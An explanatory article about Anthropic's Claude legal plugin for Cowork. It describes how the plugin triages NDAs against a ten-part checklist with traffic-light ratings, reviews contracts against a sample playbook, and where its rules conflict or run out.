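# What Anthropic's February 2026 Claude legal plugin does for in-house legal teams

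## What did Anthropic release, and for whom?

The Claude legal plugin is a free, open-source package of instructions for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It lets Claude sort incoming non-disclosure agreements, check contracts against a company's negotiating positions, and draft routine legal replies and briefings. Anthropic wrote it for in-house legal teams, the lawyers and support staff a company employs rather than the outside law firms it hires. Anthropic released it on 30 January 2026 as one of eleven plugins for Claude Cowork, a desktop application in which Claude carries out multi-step tasks across a user's files and connected programs.

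### The work of an in-house legal team

According to Bloomberg Law's *Guide to Legal Contract Management*, corporate counsel often manage a high volume of contracts and spend a significant part of their working day drafting, editing and negotiating them. Many of these contracts are similar. In-house lawyers also spend a good deal of their remaining time on recurring questions from colleagues, such as whether the company already has an agreement with a supplier, whether sales can sign a document, or what customer service should tell someone who wants a copy of their personal data.

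Companies have few in-house lawyers to answer questions. *Total Legal Spend by Company Revenue Hits Six-Year Low In 2026* (Association of Corporate Counsel, 2026) covers a survey of 576 legal departments in 45 countries. The median department had one lawyer for every 367 company employees and three lawyers for every billion dollars of revenue. The *2026 ACC Law Department Benchmarking Report* (Major, Lindsey & Africa, 2026) gives the earlier figure as 300 employees per lawyer. Major, Lindsey & Africa, which worked on the survey, recruits lawyers and so has an interest in telling companies that their legal departments are too small, but a simple headcount ratio leaves little room for distortion.

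Suppose one of these companies wants to buy payroll software. The vendor needs to know how the company pays its staff, and the company wants to see features that the vendor has not yet announced. So before discussing details, they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information confidential. Most NDAs are nearly identical, and the lawyer reads each one mainly to catch the occasional one that contains an unwelcome term.

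When a purchase contract arrives in the vendor's wording, a well-organised legal team checks it against a playbook. This is a written record of the company's negotiating positions: what it prefers, what it will accept, and what needs senior approval. The Association of Corporate Counsel, in its playbook-writing guide *Ten Things*, also includes executives and sales staff among the playbook's readers, since they need to know which contracts the company will walk away from.

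Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin*, the README file (introductory documentation) that comes with the plugin, includes a sample playbook. One entry covers limitation of liability, the clause that caps what one side can owe the other if things go wrong. The standard position is a cap of 12 months' fees, the same for both sides, and anything from 6 to 24 months is acceptable. A contract with no cap goes to a more senior lawyer or to outside counsel. For payroll software that costs $10,000 a month, the company would ask for a cap of $120,000 and accept anything from $60,000 to $240,000.

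Suppose the vendor's draft sets the cap at three months' fees, or $30,000. The company's lawyer crosses out "three", writes "twelve" beside it, and sends the contract back with this redline, a proposed change marked against the original wording. The plugin's instructions, which Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic Moves Into Legal Tech* (2026) reproduces at some length, call for redlines in exact language that a lawyer could insert unchanged, with a short reason suitable for showing the other side.

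### Claude Cowork and its plugins

Cowork grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Developers had started using Claude Code for all sorts of other work, and Anthropic built a simpler version for everyone else, which it released as a research preview on 12 January 2026. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), explains how it differs from an ordinary chat. The user gives Claude access to a chosen folder, where it can read, edit and create files, so the user doesn't have to paste documents into a chat window or copy the answers out. The user sets a task, such as turning receipt screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Claude makes a plan and works through it, reporting its progress and asking before it takes any significant action.

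At first, Cowork had no information specific to a particular trade or company. A general assistant can read a contract, but it has no information about a company's own rules, such as never accepting a three-month liability cap. Anthropic introduced plugins to supply this information. A plugin is a bundle of files that sets Claude up for one kind of job, and it has three main parts.

A skill is a text file of instructions for one kind of task, which Claude uses automatically when such a task comes up. A command is an instruction that the user types, such as `/triage-nda`, to start a set workflow. A connector lets Claude read from or act in another program, such as a company's email or document store. Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for linking AI tools to outside systems. LawSites' *Anthropic's Legal Plugin for Claude Cowork May Be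 the Opening Salvo* (2026) says MCP is valuable to lawyers because it lets Claude draft using the team's own matters and documents, which a chatbot without connectors can't access.

Anthropic's *Plugins overview* lists a fourth possible component, sub-agents, which handle parts of a job in parallel. Anthropic's published file listing for the legal plugin includes no sub-agents.

All of this is plain text. *Knowledge Work Plugins*, the README for the whole set of eleven, describes the contents as Markdown (text with simple formatting marks) and JSON (a common format for settings), with no code. A lawyer can open the legal plugin's files in any text editor and read every instruction in them. For example, one contract-review instruction is to read the entire contract before flagging any issue, because clauses affect each other. A broad cap on liability may make a promise to compensate the other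 side less alarming.

The plugin includes no new AI model or legal database. In Reed Smith's *Claude Cowork Legal Plugin*, a trademark lawyer at the firm describes it as a set of good prompts and workflow maps on top of Claude's existing model, and says none of it is groundbreaking. Damien Behan, technology director at the law firm Brodies, told Goodman in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* that a firm could download the same prompts and use them with any large language model. He thought the real difference was Cowork, where Claude can read files on the user's computer and connect to other systems through MCP.

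Both descriptions fit the files. The plugin supplies a method and a format for the results, while whichever Claude model is in use does the reading and legal reasoning. A model upgrade can therefore improve the results without any edits to the files. Upgrades come often. Anthropic's release notes (2026) record the launch of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 5 February, six days after the plugin.

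### What the legal plugin contains

The original version has five commands.

| Command | What Claude does |
|---|---|
| `/review-contract` | Compares a contract with the company's playbook clause by clause and proposes redlines |
| `/triage-nda` | Sorts an incoming NDA by how much of a lawyer's attention it needs |
| `/vendor-check` | Looks up existing agreements with a named vendor, with their expiry dates and key terms |
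| `/brief` | Prepares a morning summary, research on a legal question, or a quick briefing on a developing incident |
| `/respond` | Drafts a reply to a common type of inquiry from the company's own templates |

It also has six skills.

| Skill | What the instructions cover |
|---|---|
| `contract-review` | Analysing a contract against a playbook, classifying departures from it, and writing redlines |
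| `nda-triage` | Screening criteria for NDAs, rules for rating them, and where to send each one next |
| `compliance` | European and Californian privacy law, data processing agreements, and people's requests about their own data |
| `canned-responses` | Managing reply templates, and recognising when a template will not do |
| `legal-risk-assessment` | Grading how serious a legal risk is and when to pass it upwards |
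| `meeting-briefing` | Gathering background for a meeting and keeping track of what people agreed to do |

The two lists overlap by design. A lawyer types `/triage-nda` to start the sorting, and the criteria for it sit in the `nda-triage` skill. The skills for compliance, risk assessment and meetings have no command of the same name, so Claude turns to them when the work calls for it. (Anthropic has since merged the two lists. Version 1.2.0, in a later edition of Anthropic's *Legal*, has nine skills, each of which the user can also call as a command, and some of the names have changed.)

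The `/brief` command gives the legal team an internal summary of, for example, the contract requests that came in overnight and the deadlines coming up. Its name could mislead American lawyers, who usually use "brief" to mean a written argument for a court, and Anthropic's *Legal*, the plugin's page in the company's directory, does advertise help to "draft legal briefs".

Claude reports its findings on both contracts and NDAs in traffic-light colours. An NDA gets one colour for the whole document. Green means it can go forward for signature under the company's standard approval, yellow means a lawyer should look at specific issues, and red means it has significant problems and needs a full review. In a longer contract, each clause gets its own colour, and Claude offers redlines for the yellow and red ones. A green rating is Claude's recommendation, and Anthropic warns that licensed attorneys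 should review the plugin's output before anyone relies on it for a legal decision.

Anthropic preconfigured connectors for Slack (workplace chat), Box and Egnyte (file storage), Atlassian (whose Jira software tracks tasks) and Microsoft 365 (email, calendar and documents). The plugin works without them, but when Claude cannot reach a system, it notes the gap and suggests that somebody check by hand. Lack of access hardly affects the review of a contract that the lawyer has just uploaded, but `/vendor-check` is of little use without it because the command works by searching the company's systems.

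Anthropic names four groups of intended users in the README:

- commercial counsel, who negotiate contracts, manage vendors and support deals
- product counsel, who review new products, terms of service, privacy policies and intellectual property questions
- privacy and compliance staff, who deal with data protection rules and follow changes in regulation
- litigation support staff, who tell colleagues to preserve documents for a lawsuit, prepare document reviews and write case briefings

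Of these groups, commercial counsel get by far the most out of the plugin, since three of the five commands concern contracts. Privacy staff get their own skill and reply templates for data requests. Litigation support staff get a template category for preservation notices, plus the general briefing command. Product counsel get the least, because no command in the original set is specifically for reviewing products or terms of service. They would have to rely on the compliance and risk skills.

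It is also unclear how much Anthropic's own lawyers use the plugin. The launch announcement, *Customize Cowork with plugins*, describes all eleven plugins as "built and used by our own team", which implies that somebody had tried this one on real legal work before release. The README for the set has a weaker phrase, "built and inspired by our own work", which does not imply this.

### The release date

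Anthropic announced the eleven plugins on 30 January 2026. Besides the legal plugin, the set included plugins for productivity, enterprise search, sales, finance, data, marketing, customer support, product management and biology research, and one for building new plugins. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) reported the news the same day, based on materials Anthropic had shared, and mentioned legal plugins for reviewing documents and flagging compliance risks.

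Many accounts give a later date because the legal and financial press didn't cover the release until after the weekend. Artificial Lawyer published its report on Monday 2 February. *AI and the legal profession*, by Kozaris, Campbell and Kumaragamage of the Australian law firm Allens, treats that Monday as the release date. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic unveils Claude legal plugin and causes market meltdown* mentions the unveiling and the stock market's reaction on 3 February in the same sentence, so readers could easily take the 3rd for the launch date. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), published on 3 February, correctly puts the launch on the previous Friday.

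The legal plugin, one item in a list of eleven, was four days old when investors noticed it on Tuesday 3 February. Shares in legal-data and software companies fell, with Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, down nearly 18%.

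## How does it sort incoming non-disclosure agreements?

With `/triage-nda`, Claude works through six steps, from accepting an NDA to recommending who should handle it next. The original criteria are in Anthropic's *NDA Triage Skill*, and the later merged file, *triage-nda*, has the same checklist and colour rules.

### The six steps

Claude starts by accepting the NDA, which can be a PDF, a Word file, a link or pasted text.

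It then looks for the company's own NDA criteria in `legal.local.md`, a settings file that also holds the playbook for longer contracts. The criteria should cover whether an NDA must be mutual (both sides promise secrecy) or can be one-way, how long it can last, which terms the company refuses, and which carveouts it requires. A carveout is an exception to the duty of secrecy, such as one for information that was already public. The company can also add other requirements.

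If Claude finds no criteria, it applies Anthropic's defaults and must say so in its report. By default, an NDA should be mutual, unless only the company is disclosing information, and should last two to three years, or up to five for trade secrets. It needs four carveouts, must use the law of a reasonable commercial jurisdiction, and can't stop either side from competing or from recruiting the other's staff. It should have no residuals clause, or only a narrow one. A residuals clause lets the recipient use whatever its staff remember of the confidential information. Anthropic based its sample positions on American law and tells companies elsewhere to replace them.

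In the third step, Claude screens the NDA against a ten-part checklist, and in the fourth it chooses a colour. It then writes a report and, in the sixth step, suggests where the NDA should go. Claude does not sign the NDA or send it to anyone in this workflow.

The plugin contains no code, so no program forces Claude to check every item. Wagner (2026) criticises this in *Before the market declared SaaS dead, it should have tested Anthropic's new tools first*, arguing that nothing ensures Claude has evaluated every position in a playbook. Wagner's company sells rival contract software, but anyone can confirm the point by reading the plugin's files. The best safeguard is the report's results table, where a missing row suggests that Claude skipped a check. Anthropic's template names only four of the rows and leaves the rest to "etc.", so a careful legal team might write out the others.

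### The ten-part checklist

Anthropic gives reasons for only a few of the items. The rest are easier to understand through an example, such as the earlier one of a company that wants to see a vendor's payroll software.

1. Structure. Claude works out whether the NDA is mutual or one-way and whether that suits the deal. Here both sides will share secrets, so an NDA that protected only the vendor would leave the company's pay data exposed. Claude also checks that the document stands alone, because the meaning of a confidentiality clause inside a larger contract can depend on the rest of that contract.

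2. Definition of confidential information. If the definition covers all information of any kind, the company's staff can't tell what they are free to repeat. The definition also shouldn't take in public information or the company's own independent work. Some NDAs protect only what the discloser has marked as confidential, and Anthropic accepts a rule that gives people 30 days to confirm a conversation in writing.

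3. The recipient's duties. The recipient should take reasonable care, use the information only for the stated purpose, and share it only with people who need it and have similar duties of secrecy. Claude looks out for impractical demands, such as encrypting all communications or keeping physical logs, which a busy company would probably breach by accident.

4. Carveouts. The checklist has five: information that is public, that the recipient already knew, that it developed independently, that it properly received from someone else, or that the law compels it to disclose. Suppose the company's engineers are already building a shift-scheduling tool and the vendor demonstrates a similar one. Without the independent-development carveout, the vendor could claim that the company's tool came from its secrets. Without the one for legal compulsion, obeying a court order could put the company in breach.

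5. Permitted disclosures. The company has to be able to show the information to employees, contractors and professional advisers, and sometimes to other companies in its group. If the NDA mentions only employees, the company can't send the vendor's price list to its outside accountant.

6. Duration. An NDA usually has two periods. The term is how long the agreement itself runs, and one to three years is standard. The survival period is how long secrecy continues afterwards, normally two to five years. With a three-year term and five-year survival, the company would have to protect something it learned on the first day for eight years. Anthropic advises against perpetual duties except for trade secrets.

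7. Return and destruction. When the agreement ends, or when the discloser asks, the recipient returns or destroys the information. The company needs an exception for copies that it keeps for legal reasons or in routine backups, since deleting one vendor's slides from years of backup files may be impossible. A certificate of destruction is reasonable, but Anthropic considers a sworn affidavit onerous.

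8. Remedies. It is normal for an NDA to recognise that a court may order someone to stop a leak, because money often can't repair the damage. Claude flags liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance, since the company might owe the full amount for a trivial slip. In a mutual NDA, both sides should have the same remedies.

9. Terms that don't belong. Claude looks for promises not to recruit the other side's staff (non-solicitation), not to compete, or not to hold similar talks with anyone else (exclusivity). An exclusivity clause would stop the company from comparing several payroll vendors, which is probably why it wanted the demonstration. Claude also looks for residuals clauses, transfers or licences of intellectual property, audit rights, and standstills, which restrict takeover moves and make sense only in mergers and acquisitions.

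10. Governing law. The NDA should use the law of an established commercial jurisdiction, with courts in the same or a related place, so that the company doesn't have to fight an unfamiliar case far from home. Anthropic prefers litigation to compulsory arbitration for ordinary NDAs.

### How Claude chooses the colour

Claude rates an NDA green only if it meets all ten conditions in the second column below. One fault from the third column is enough for yellow, provided the NDA is not "fundamentally problematic". One fault from the last column is enough for red, however good the rest of the document is. A dash means that Anthropic wrote no rule.

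| Subject | Green needs | Yellow fault | Red fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Mutual, or one-way in the right direction | Minor imbalance in a mutual NDA | One-way when the company needs mutual, or the wrong way round |
| Definition | Reasonable scope | Broader than preferred; or a workable marking rule | Could cover public information or independent work |
| Carveouts | All present | One missing but easy to add | Critical ones missing, especially independent development or legal compulsion |
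| Duration | Term of 1–3 years, survival of 2–5 | Longer but within the market range, such as a 5-year term or 7-year survival | 10 years or more, or perpetual without a trade-secret reason |
| Residuals clause | None, or a narrow one | A narrow one, limited to unaided memory | Broad enough to act as a licence |
| Recruiting, competing, exclusivity | No such restrictions | – | Non-solicitation or non-compete; exclusivity or standstill without a business reason |
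| Permitted disclosures | Employees, contractors and advisers | – | – |
| Return and destruction | Exception for legal and compliance copies | No explicit exception | – |
| Remedies | No liquidated damages | – | Liquidated damages or penalties |
| Governing law | Reasonable jurisdiction | Acceptable but not preferred | Highly unfavourable, with compulsory arbitration |
| Anything else | – | Unusual but harmless, such as a duty to report a possible breach | Transfer or licence of intellectual property; audit rights without reasonable limits; not really an NDA |

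The colour determines the recommended route.

| Colour | Recommendation | Suggested time |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Approve and send for signature under the company's standing rules on who can sign | Same day |
| Yellow | Send to the designated reviewer with the specific issues listed | 1–2 business days |
| Red | Do not sign; a lawyer does a full review and prepares a counterproposal or the company's standard form | 3–5 business days |

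The times apply to the people who handle the NDA after Claude finishes. Anthropic expects a lawyer to settle most yellow NDAs in a single pass. If the company has set rules about who reviews what, Claude names the person or role responsible for yellow and red NDAs and adds a short summary for them.

### One NDA in three versions

Suppose the payroll vendor sends its NDA and the company hasn't written any criteria, so Claude uses the defaults.

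Version A is a mutual NDA with a three-year term, five-year survival and Delaware law. Its residuals clause covers only general know-how that staff retain in unaided memory, and excludes trade secrets and patented information. Everything else is standard. Version B is the same document without the independent-development carveout. Version C also lacks that carveout and adds a mutual promise not to recruit or hire the other side's employees for two years.

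Version C is red on any reading of the rules. Laid out on Anthropic's template, the report would look roughly like this (the names and section numbers are invented):

> NDA Triage Report
>
> - Classification: RED
> - Parties: Northfield Foods (the company) and Tallow Payroll (the vendor)
> - Type: Mutual
> - Term: 3 years, plus 5 years' survival
> - Governing Law: Delaware
> - Review Basis: Default Standards
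>
> Screening Results
>
> | Criterion | Status | Notes |
> |---|---|---|
> | Mutual Obligations | PASS | Both parties have the same duties |
> | Definition Scope | PASS | Non-public information shared for the software evaluation |
> | Term | PASS | Term and survival are both within the standard range |
> | Standard Carveouts | FAIL | No exception for independent development |
> | Recipient's Duties | PASS | Reasonable care; use limited to the evaluation |
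> | Permitted Disclosures | PASS | Employees, contractors and advisers |
> | Return and Destruction | PASS | Exception for legal and backup copies |
> | Remedies | PASS | Injunctions available to both sides; no fixed damages |
> | Residuals Clause | FLAG | Section 7 covers unaided memory only |
> | Non-solicitation | FAIL | Section 9 bars recruiting and hiring for two years |
> | Governing Law | PASS | Delaware law and courts |
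>
> Issues Found
>
> Issue 1 – RED: restriction on hiring. Risk: the company could breach the NDA by hiring someone who answered a public job advertisement. Suggested fix: delete Section 9. If the vendor insists, limit it to targeted recruiting and 12 months.
>
> Issue 2 – RED: missing carveout. Risk: the vendor could claim that the company's own products derive from the vendor's information. Suggested fix: add "information the receiving party develops independently, without using or referring to Confidential Information".
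>
> Issue 3 – YELLOW: residuals clause. Risk: the vendor's staff may use general know-how they remember from the company. Suggested fix: delete Section 7, or confirm that it excludes trade secrets and grants no licence.
>
> Recommendation: Do not sign. Send the company's standard NDA, or return this one with the changes above.
>
> Next Steps: (1) Commercial counsel reviews Sections 7 and 9 and the missing carveout. (2) Counsel replies to the vendor.
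>
> This is a screening tool. Counsel should review any item the user is uncertain about.

An agreement rated red may need little work to fix. A lawyer could repair version C by deleting one clause and adding one sentence, and Anthropic's instructions describe how to approach both changes.

The triage report includes suggested wording, but it isn't a marked-up contract. Claude can mark up the contract if the lawyer asks for that next, but the triage instructions require only the report. Anthropic's May 2026 deployment guide, *Claude for the legal industry*, instead describes a lawyer who types `/nda-triage` and gets "a clean redline in ninety seconds".

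### Where the rules conflict or run out

Version A is harder to classify than version C. It meets all ten green conditions, one of which allows its narrow residuals clause, but such a clause is also listed as a yellow fault. Anthropic's other instructions conflict too. In the sample settings, Anthropic calls a narrow residuals clause acceptable, but the advice accompanying the colour rules is to resist residuals clauses.

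Yellow is the better answer for version A. A needless yellow takes a lawyer a few minutes to review, but after a mistaken green the company may sign without any lawyer seeing the document. The green and yellow rules also overlap on marking. According to the checklist, 30 days to confirm a conversation in writing is standard, and no green condition forbids it, but a workable marking requirement counts as a yellow fault.

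Version B could be yellow or red. It fits the yellow rule because it lacks one carveout, which a lawyer could add in a sentence. But the red rule names that carveout, independent development, as critical. Red is the more natural reading because a specific rule should normally prevail over a general one, although Anthropic doesn't tell Claude to apply that principle.

The yellow examples for duration are a five-year term and seven-year survival, and red begins at ten years. The rules don't specify whether an eight-year term is within the market range. They also don't cover very short agreements. A six-month NDA fails the green test, which requires at least a year, but being too short isn't a yellow or red fault.

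Some checklist items also have no matching colour rule. An NDA that required the company to encrypt every message would fail the third part of the checklist but still meet all ten green conditions as written. An NDA that allowed disclosure to employees but not to contractors or advisers would fail the green test without having any of the listed faults.

Anthropic's lists of carveouts differ too. The checklist has five. The defaults have four, omitting prior knowledge, and the sample settings in the README have three, omitting legal compulsion as well. A company that copied the sample unchanged would leave out a carveout whose absence Anthropic treats as a red fault.

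Claude Marketplaces' *Triage Nda*, a listing in an independent directory last updated on 21 August 2026, still has the same rules, with the same conflicts.

Claude has to fill the gaps with its own judgement. It will often do so sensibly, and would probably flag an eight-year term for a lawyer's attention. But it might give the same NDA different colours in two reviews, and a new Claude model might resolve the conflicts differently.

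A company can avoid most of this by writing its own criteria. For the problems above, a few lines in `legal.local.md` would be enough:

- Narrow residuals clause: yellow. Any other residuals clause: red.
- Missing carveout for independent development or legal compulsion: red. Any other single missing carveout: yellow.
- Term over three years or survival over five, but under ten: yellow. Term under one year: yellow.
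- Written marking within 30 days: green.
- Any failed check that no colour rule covers: yellow.
- If these criteria conflict with the plugin's built-in rules, use these criteria.

The last line is worth including because Anthropic's colour rules contain fixed numbers, and the file has no explicit instruction that the company's numbers override them. Anthropic clearly intended them to, since the report has a field for whether Claude used the company's playbook or the defaults.

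Companies may reasonably choose very different criteria. The example in Panaversity's *NDA Triage and Management*, a lesson from an online course about the plugin, sends any NDA with a residuals clause to senior counsel. A mutual non-solicitation clause limited to the employees directly involved gets only an ordinary lawyer's review. Anthropic's built-in rules are stricter about the non-solicitation clause and more relaxed about a narrow residuals clause. (The lesson also states that the plugin automatically gives every residuals clause its most serious rating. That is true of the course's criteria but not of Anthropic's.)

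In *Automated NDA Triage*, the technology company Rokt describes a separate system it built for itself, which also uses traffic-light colours. Rokt put all its legal judgement in the playbook and limited its prompts to mechanical instructions, such as quoting clauses exactly. It advises other teams to start with classification alone and add redlines once it is reliable.

*NDA Review*, the equivalent skill in Anthropic's newer plugin for commercial lawyers, has no built-in positions on NDA terms, because law, markets and companies' appetite for risk vary too much. If the company's playbook doesn't cover a term, Claude asks the user for the company's position and records the answer for the next NDA. A non-solicitation clause makes an NDA at least yellow, and red only if the playbook classifies it as red.

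A company should test its criteria on NDAs that its lawyers have already reviewed. Anthropic's *Organize your legal workflows using Projects*, which covers NDA review in a different Claude feature, suggests using three to five. But if one NDA in ten deserves a red rating, five picked at random will include no red ones about 59% of the time. A better test would use documents like versions A and B, where the lawyers know what they decided and Claude has to make a choice.

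### Whether a lawyer has to read a green NDA

Anthropic's instructions also conflict on whether green NDAs need legal review. The rule for green is "No counsel review required," but near the top of the same file, Anthropic tells Claude that qualified legal professionals should review all analysis before anyone relies on it. Anyone who signs an NDA because Claude rated it green is relying on that analysis. In the README, Anthropic also tells users to approve green NDAs directly, despite its warning about attorney review.

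The two instructions are compatible if a lawyer runs the command, because "no counsel review" would then mean that no second lawyer has to review the NDA. This fits the README's example, in which the sales team sends an NDA to the legal team and someone there runs the triage. But legal teams also employ people who aren't lawyers, and in Panaversity's version a business unit manager approves the lowest-risk NDAs.

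Lawyers could also review the criteria once instead of reading every NDA. For example, a lawyer could decide that three-year mutual NDAs under Delaware law are acceptable, and colleagues could then sign them based on that decision. This is a sensible way to delegate, but it depends on Claude reading each document correctly. If Claude overlooks a non-compete clause, the report would show a pass in that row, and a lawyer who read only the report wouldn't find the mistake.

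Having a lawyer skim even the low-risk NDAs may add little time. In a Panaversity exercise, a company receives 30 NDAs a month and a lawyer spends 35 minutes on each, or 17.5 hours in total. If 65% are low-risk and need no lawyer, the course estimates that the remaining work would take three to four hours. If a lawyer still spent five minutes skimming each of those 19 or 20 low-risk NDAs, that would add a little over an hour and a half, and the total would still be less than a third of the original. The figures are a classroom example rather than measurements, but they suggest that a company can get most of the time savings by shortening the lawyer's reading rather than eliminating it.

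Anthropic is more cautious about green ratings in its newer instructions. The May guide has lawyers "reviewing and approving the agent's outputs before anything moves downstream". In the NDA Review skill, Claude can't give a green rating unless an attorney has reviewed the company's NDA positions, because otherwise, Anthropic says, "a non-lawyer set the positions the next non-lawyer relies on". If the user isn't a lawyer, Claude must also ask whether they have discussed the NDA with one. If they haven't, it prepares a one-page summary for them to take to a lawyer. It can't go on to signature without an explicit yes, although it has to take the user's word.

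## How does it review longer contracts?

For longer contracts, Anthropic's instructions for the command */review-contract* have eight steps. Claude takes the contract, asks about the deal, loads the playbook, compares the clauses against it, rates the differences, writes redlines, summarises the effect on the business and suggests an approval route.

### Questions before the review

Claude accepts contracts in the same formats as NDAs. It then asks which side the company is on, when the deal has to close, whether the user has any particular concerns, and what else it should know, such as the size of the deal or an existing relationship with the other party. If the user answers only some of these questions, Claude goes ahead and notes its assumptions.

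The first question matters most. A payroll vendor can seriously harm a customer, for example by paying the wrong taxes or leaking employees' salaries, while the customer's main duty is to pay its bill. A low cap on both sides' liability therefore mostly protects the vendor. Claude should oppose the cap when working for the customer and support it when working for the vendor.

### The sample playbook

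Claude next looks for the playbook in the company's settings file. The playbook has three levels, which Anthropic calls the standard position, the acceptable range (terms the lawyers can agree to on their own) and the escalation trigger (a term that must go to senior or outside counsel). Anthropic's sample playbook covers six kinds of clause.

| Clause | Standard position | Acceptable range | Escalation trigger |
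|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | Same cap for both sides, at 12 months' fees | 6–24 months' fees | No cap, or liability for consequential damages |
| Indemnification | Both sides cover intellectual property infringement and data breaches | Cover for outsiders' claims only | One-way or uncapped duties |
| Intellectual property | Each side keeps what it already owned; the customer owns its data | – | Broad transfers, or work-for-hire terms that reach existing property |
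| Data protection | A data processing agreement, notice of sub-processors, deletion at the end, and notice of breaches within 72 hours | – | No such agreement, or transfers abroad without safeguards |
| Term and termination | One year, with a right to leave on 30 days' notice | Several years, with a right to leave after the initial term | Automatic renewal without a notice period, or no right to leave without cause |
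| Governing law | The company's own choice | New York, Delaware, California, or England and Wales | Unusual jurisdictions, or compulsory arbitration in an unfavourable place |

Consequential damages are indirect losses, such as a sale the company loses because its staff are busy correcting payslips. Indemnification is a promise to cover the other side's losses, usually when an outsider sues. If a rival software company sues the customer, claiming that the payroll program copied its code, the vendor would pay for the defence. Anthropic tells Claude to watch for an indemnity that covers "any breach", because such a clause can turn a capped liability into an uncapped one.

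Work-for-hire is an American copyright rule under which the employer or commissioning party owns a work from the start. Anthropic is concerned that a work-for-hire clause could cover more than the work the contract pays for. Claude also checks feedback clauses, which can give a vendor permanent rights to any improvement a customer suggests.

A data processing agreement (DPA) sets out how a vendor may handle personal data. Sub-processors are the vendor's subcontractors that handle the data, such as a hosting company. Payroll records contain salaries and bank details, so the DPA may be the most important part of the contract for this customer.

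Many contracts include a DPA only by linking to a web page. *Vendor Agreement Review*, a skill from the newer plugin for commercial lawyers, tells Claude to distinguish a missing DPA from one it hasn't read, and to offer to fetch the linked document. The February plugin has no such instruction, so the lawyer should upload the DPA along with the contract.

Two rows of the sample have no acceptable range. If the payroll vendor offers to report breaches within 96 hours, that misses the 72-hour standard but doesn't trigger escalation, so Claude has to decide how serious it is. Panaversity's *The Negotiation Playbook* includes a playbook for an example company that fills this gap with an acceptable range of up to 96 hours.

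The sample also has one set of positions for both buying and selling. A one-way indemnity from a vendor is good for the customer, as is a vendor's unlimited liability, but the sample lists both as triggers. Claude may allow for this, since it has information about which side the company is on. The newer plugin has separate playbooks for sales and purchases, and a company using the February version could write a heading for each in its file.

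### What Claude checks in each clause

Claude's review covers at least twelve subjects: the six in the sample, plus confidentiality, warranties, insurance, assignment (transferring the contract to someone else), force majeure (events outside anyone's control) and payment. Anthropic gives detailed guidance on the first six and one line on each of the others.

A company that adopts the sample unchanged therefore has no position on half the clauses on the list. Claude reviews those clauses against general commercial standards, but the report template has a single "Review Basis" field for the whole contract. A report marked "Playbook" may be based on the playbook for liability and on Claude's general knowledge for insurance. The entry for each clause has a line for the playbook position, which should show which basis Claude used.

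For each subject, Claude notes whether the clause is present, absent or unusual. It also looks for clauses that undo each other. For example, a contract might cap liability except for breaches of Section 5. If Section 5 contains most of the vendor's duties, the cap hardly limits the vendor's liability.

Anthropic's instructions conflict on how Claude should look for problems in very long contracts. Claude should read the whole contract before flagging any issue, but if the contract is 50 pages or more, it should offer to start with the most important sections. If a lawyer accepts that offer, the first results are best treated as provisional.

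### Reviews without a playbook

If Claude finds no playbook, it tells the user and offers either to help the company write one or to review the contract against "widely-accepted commercial standards". Anthropic's *Contract Review Skill*, the original February instructions, requires Claude to clearly label any review against those standards so that nobody mistakes them for the company's own positions.

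Anthropic doesn't define those standards. The NDA instructions come with default numbers, but the contract instructions have only examples and lists of common problems. The 12-month cap in the documentation is a sample, and nothing directs Claude to apply it unless the company copies it into its own file. Unfiltered Bits' *Claude Enters the Legal Market*, a walkthrough from the week of the launch, credits the plugin with knowledge of market practice on liability clauses, but the files contain no market data.

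Panaversity's course illustrates the difference a playbook makes. A generic review might describe a cap as low, while a review for PayGulf, the course's example company, shows that a cap of 375,000 dirhams is 25% below the company's minimum of 500,000. These are teaching examples, not test results, but the second finding is more useful to a negotiator. Mark Pike, the Anthropic lawyer who leads its legal products, says in Artificial Lawyer's *AL Interview* (2026) that he often told customers "don't use it out of the box".

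### The American default

The sample reflects American law. NOTgithub, in *[legal] Add jurisdiction disclaimer to README*, a request on the code-sharing site GitHub, pointed out that the documentation didn't make this clear. The user was considering the plugin for standard terms under Dutch law and noticed this only after reading the sample closely. Anthropic's current warning to companies outside the United States repeats the request's wording almost exactly.

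Changing the preferred courts isn't enough, because the playbook's other positions may not be enforceable under a different law. The law varies even within the United States. *Vendor Agreement Review*, the later skill, tells Claude that California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses and that some states limit a company's power to exclude liability for gross negligence. It also has Claude compare the playbook with the law that governs each contract. The February instructions have Claude check whether the governing law is acceptable to the company, but not whether the company's other positions are enforceable under it.

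The changes can be quite specific. For example, Panaversity's playbook for a Pakistani software company requires escalating any contract governed by mainland UAE law and worth more than 500,000 dirhams, because courts there rely on the Arabic version and a translation error could change the deal.

### What green, yellow and red mean

The definitions in */review-contract* match the original February ones word for word.

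- GREEN, or "Acceptable", is for a clause that "aligns with or is better than the organization's standard position". It also covers "minor variations that are commercially reasonable and do not increase risk materially". Claude notes the clause and proposes no change.
- YELLOW, or "Negotiate", is for a clause that "falls outside the standard position but within a negotiable range". Anthropic describes such terms as "common in the market but not the organization's preference", and they call for "attention and likely negotiation, but not escalation". Claude writes a redline and a fallback, and compares the effects of accepting and negotiating.
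- RED, or "Escalate", is for a clause that "falls outside acceptable range, triggers a defined escalation criterion, or poses material risk". A senior lawyer, outside counsel or a business decision-maker has to get involved. Claude explains the risk, offers market-standard wording, estimates the exposure and recommends whom to ask.

A clause can be within the acceptable range and still be marked yellow. Anthropic's example of a yellow clause is a cap of six months' fees, which is within the sample's range but below the standard of twelve. The company's lawyer can agree to six months without asking anyone, but Claude will first suggest asking for more.

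Anthropic's examples don't always match its sample playbook. A one-way indemnity for intellectual property infringement is yellow in the examples, but any one-way indemnity is an escalation trigger in the playbook, which makes it red. A company can avoid the conflict by listing which indemnities it wants to escalate.

### A liability cap of three months' fees

The customer in the earlier example pays $10,000 a month for payroll software, and the vendor offers to cap each side's liability at three months' fees. Suppose the software later makes a tax error that costs the customer $140,000, and the cap applies to the whole loss.

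| Cap | Amount | Rating for the customer | Loss the customer would bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months' fees | $30,000 | Red | $110,000 |
| 6 months' fees | $60,000 | Yellow | $80,000 |
| 12 months' fees | $120,000 | Green | $20,000 |
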